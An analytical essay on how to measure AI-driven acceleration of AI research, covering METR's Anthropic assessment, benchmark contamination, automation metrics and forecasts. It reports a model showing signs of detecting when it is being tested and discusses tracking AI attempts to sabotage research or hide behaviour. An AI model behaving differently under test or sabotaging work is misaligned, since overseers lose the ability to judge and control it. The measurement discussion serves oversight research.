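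METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more *value* they created with AI, because questions about speed can be misleading. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week. This is much faster, but without AI she might not have thought the dashboard was worth a week of work.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet the company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that such a gap is natural because AI speeds up research work but does not supply more chips, so doubling overall progress takes much more than twice as much work.

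Linch is right about the direction of the effect, but it is too small to explain the whole gap. If work and chips matter equally and the supply of chips stays on its old trend, 3.6 times as much work would make progress 1.9 times as fast. Twelve times as much would make it about 3.5 times as fast, well above the measured rate. Linch's point also supports the sceptics' case, because the feedback loop is weaker if large increases in research work produce only small increases in progress.

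Benchmark training can also cause false alarms, because models can score higher when their training data contained the test questions or something very similar. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Questions written after a model's training has ended are a better test, because they can't have been in its training data.

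A company's assessment of itself could err in either direction. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's assessment, which he describes as commissioned by Anthropic, appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

A company has a reason to exaggerate its progress if it is about to sell shares, and a reason to understate it if its safety rules depend on a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic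 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

### False negatives

GDP can miss real gains from free goods. If a chatbot gives a patient good medical advice for free, GDP does not rise, and it may fall if the patient cancels a paid appointment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to add such gains to its tracker using its GDP-B project, which estimates what goods are worth to people rather than what they pay for them. Firms can also look unproductive for some years while they retrain staff and redesign work, as in the J-curve.

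Outsiders can't see progress in models that companies keep to themselves, such as the three behind Anthropic's latest acceleration. If companies published each model's scores and the date it finished training, outsiders could at least correct for the delay later.

Deliberate pauses also reduce measured progress. If a company that would have gained 29 ECI points in a year stopped work for six weeks, it would gain about 26, even if AI was helping its researchers more than before. A flat trend in 2027 will therefore be hard to interpret unless companies report how long they paused and which work continued.

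Testing may become less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses how well its models can improve AI. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement. The same document reports that this model showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being tested. A model that behaves differently in tests could lead the people in charge to overestimate their control.

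### Measuring automation inside the companies

*Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for better data. It proposes 14 metrics, some drawn from experiments on AI systems and others from staff surveys, records of daily work or company accounts. Together they are meant to track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI progresses, and the "oversight gap", which is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

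The most useful metric for comparing the three hypotheses may be the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score. Under feedback, the fall should get steeper while the number of human researchers stays level. In a boom, it should follow the growth in staff and in chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking computing as a share of research spending, which would rise if AI replaced researchers. That share would also rise in a chip-buying boom, so a rise is weak evidence of feedback unless headcount stops growing at the same time.

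Another proposal is to give the same research tasks to people working alone, AI systems working alone, and mixed teams. If AI systems alone did best, people would no longer be adding much to that kind of work. The trials are expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the human participants are. Short tasks with clear goals also leave out much of real research, so doing best on them would not show that an AI system could run a whole project.

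The oversight metrics could help show whether people are losing control. Companies could record which actions AI systems may take without human approval, how many defects reviewers miss in AI-written work, and how often an AI system tries to sabotage research or hide its behaviour. They could also tell a model to sabotage a simulated project and count how often their monitoring catches it. This test measures how well the monitoring works, but not how often a model would try sabotage without being told to.

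Companies have begun to publish some figures of this kind, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what values of its metrics it would limit automation. If a company doesn't set a threshold in advance, it can describe almost any result as manageable.

### What might change people's minds

Several people in this dispute have made claims that events could contradict, though few have said plainly what would change their minds. Thompson, a journalist who compares the two camps, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI cannot yet do a single job from 2022 from start to finish, "not even translator or customer support associate". Chollet's claim would fail if firms began to run whole customer-support departments without human supervision. Gary Marcus doubts that later generations will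 call any one moment the singularity, and says that any such moment won't come in this decade. One of his reasons, as quoted by The Week, is that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI often quietly rehire people. Payroll records could show whether that continues.

Some forecasts of a slowdown are more specific. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November still corresponds to about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

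In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modelled AI history as a series of S-curves. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and will decline around 2035–2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. Their main data are counts of well-known AI systems and papers up to 2023, which do not measure what the systems can do. The data also stop before the supposed midpoint, which makes them a poor guide to when growth will level off. Continued acceleration after 2027 would contradict the model's dates, but a decline in the number of new systems wouldn't show that progress in capability had slowed.

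On the other side, Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says that AI still lacks continual learning, so using it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. A model that kept learning from its work would remove both that limitation and the basis for Riemer and Peter's objection about fixed settings. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This forecast will have failed badly if Claude still leads only about a quarter of the work in late 2027.

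METR reported no clear bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within twelve months, so a stall before October 2027 would count against its assessment. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The first well-documented contribution of that kind would matter more as evidence than another high benchmark score.

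### The missing series

No independent organisation publishes regular measurements of the speed of AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest substitute, but it covers only one company at one point in time. Even after about fifteen interviews with staff and a full report of around 100 pages, METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A single estimate of the speedup can't distinguish feedback, in which the speedup keeps growing, from a steady faster pace. A second estimate would help only if it was precise enough. If METR found a year from now that progress was running at 2.5 times the old rate, that figure would still be inside the first estimate's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Evaluators would need to repeat the same measurements several times, at several companies, on tasks the companies had not seen, including some that depend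 on judgement.

Secrecy is the main obstacle. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. A total could show a general acceleration without exposing any one company's methods. But there are so few leading companies that each could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the others.
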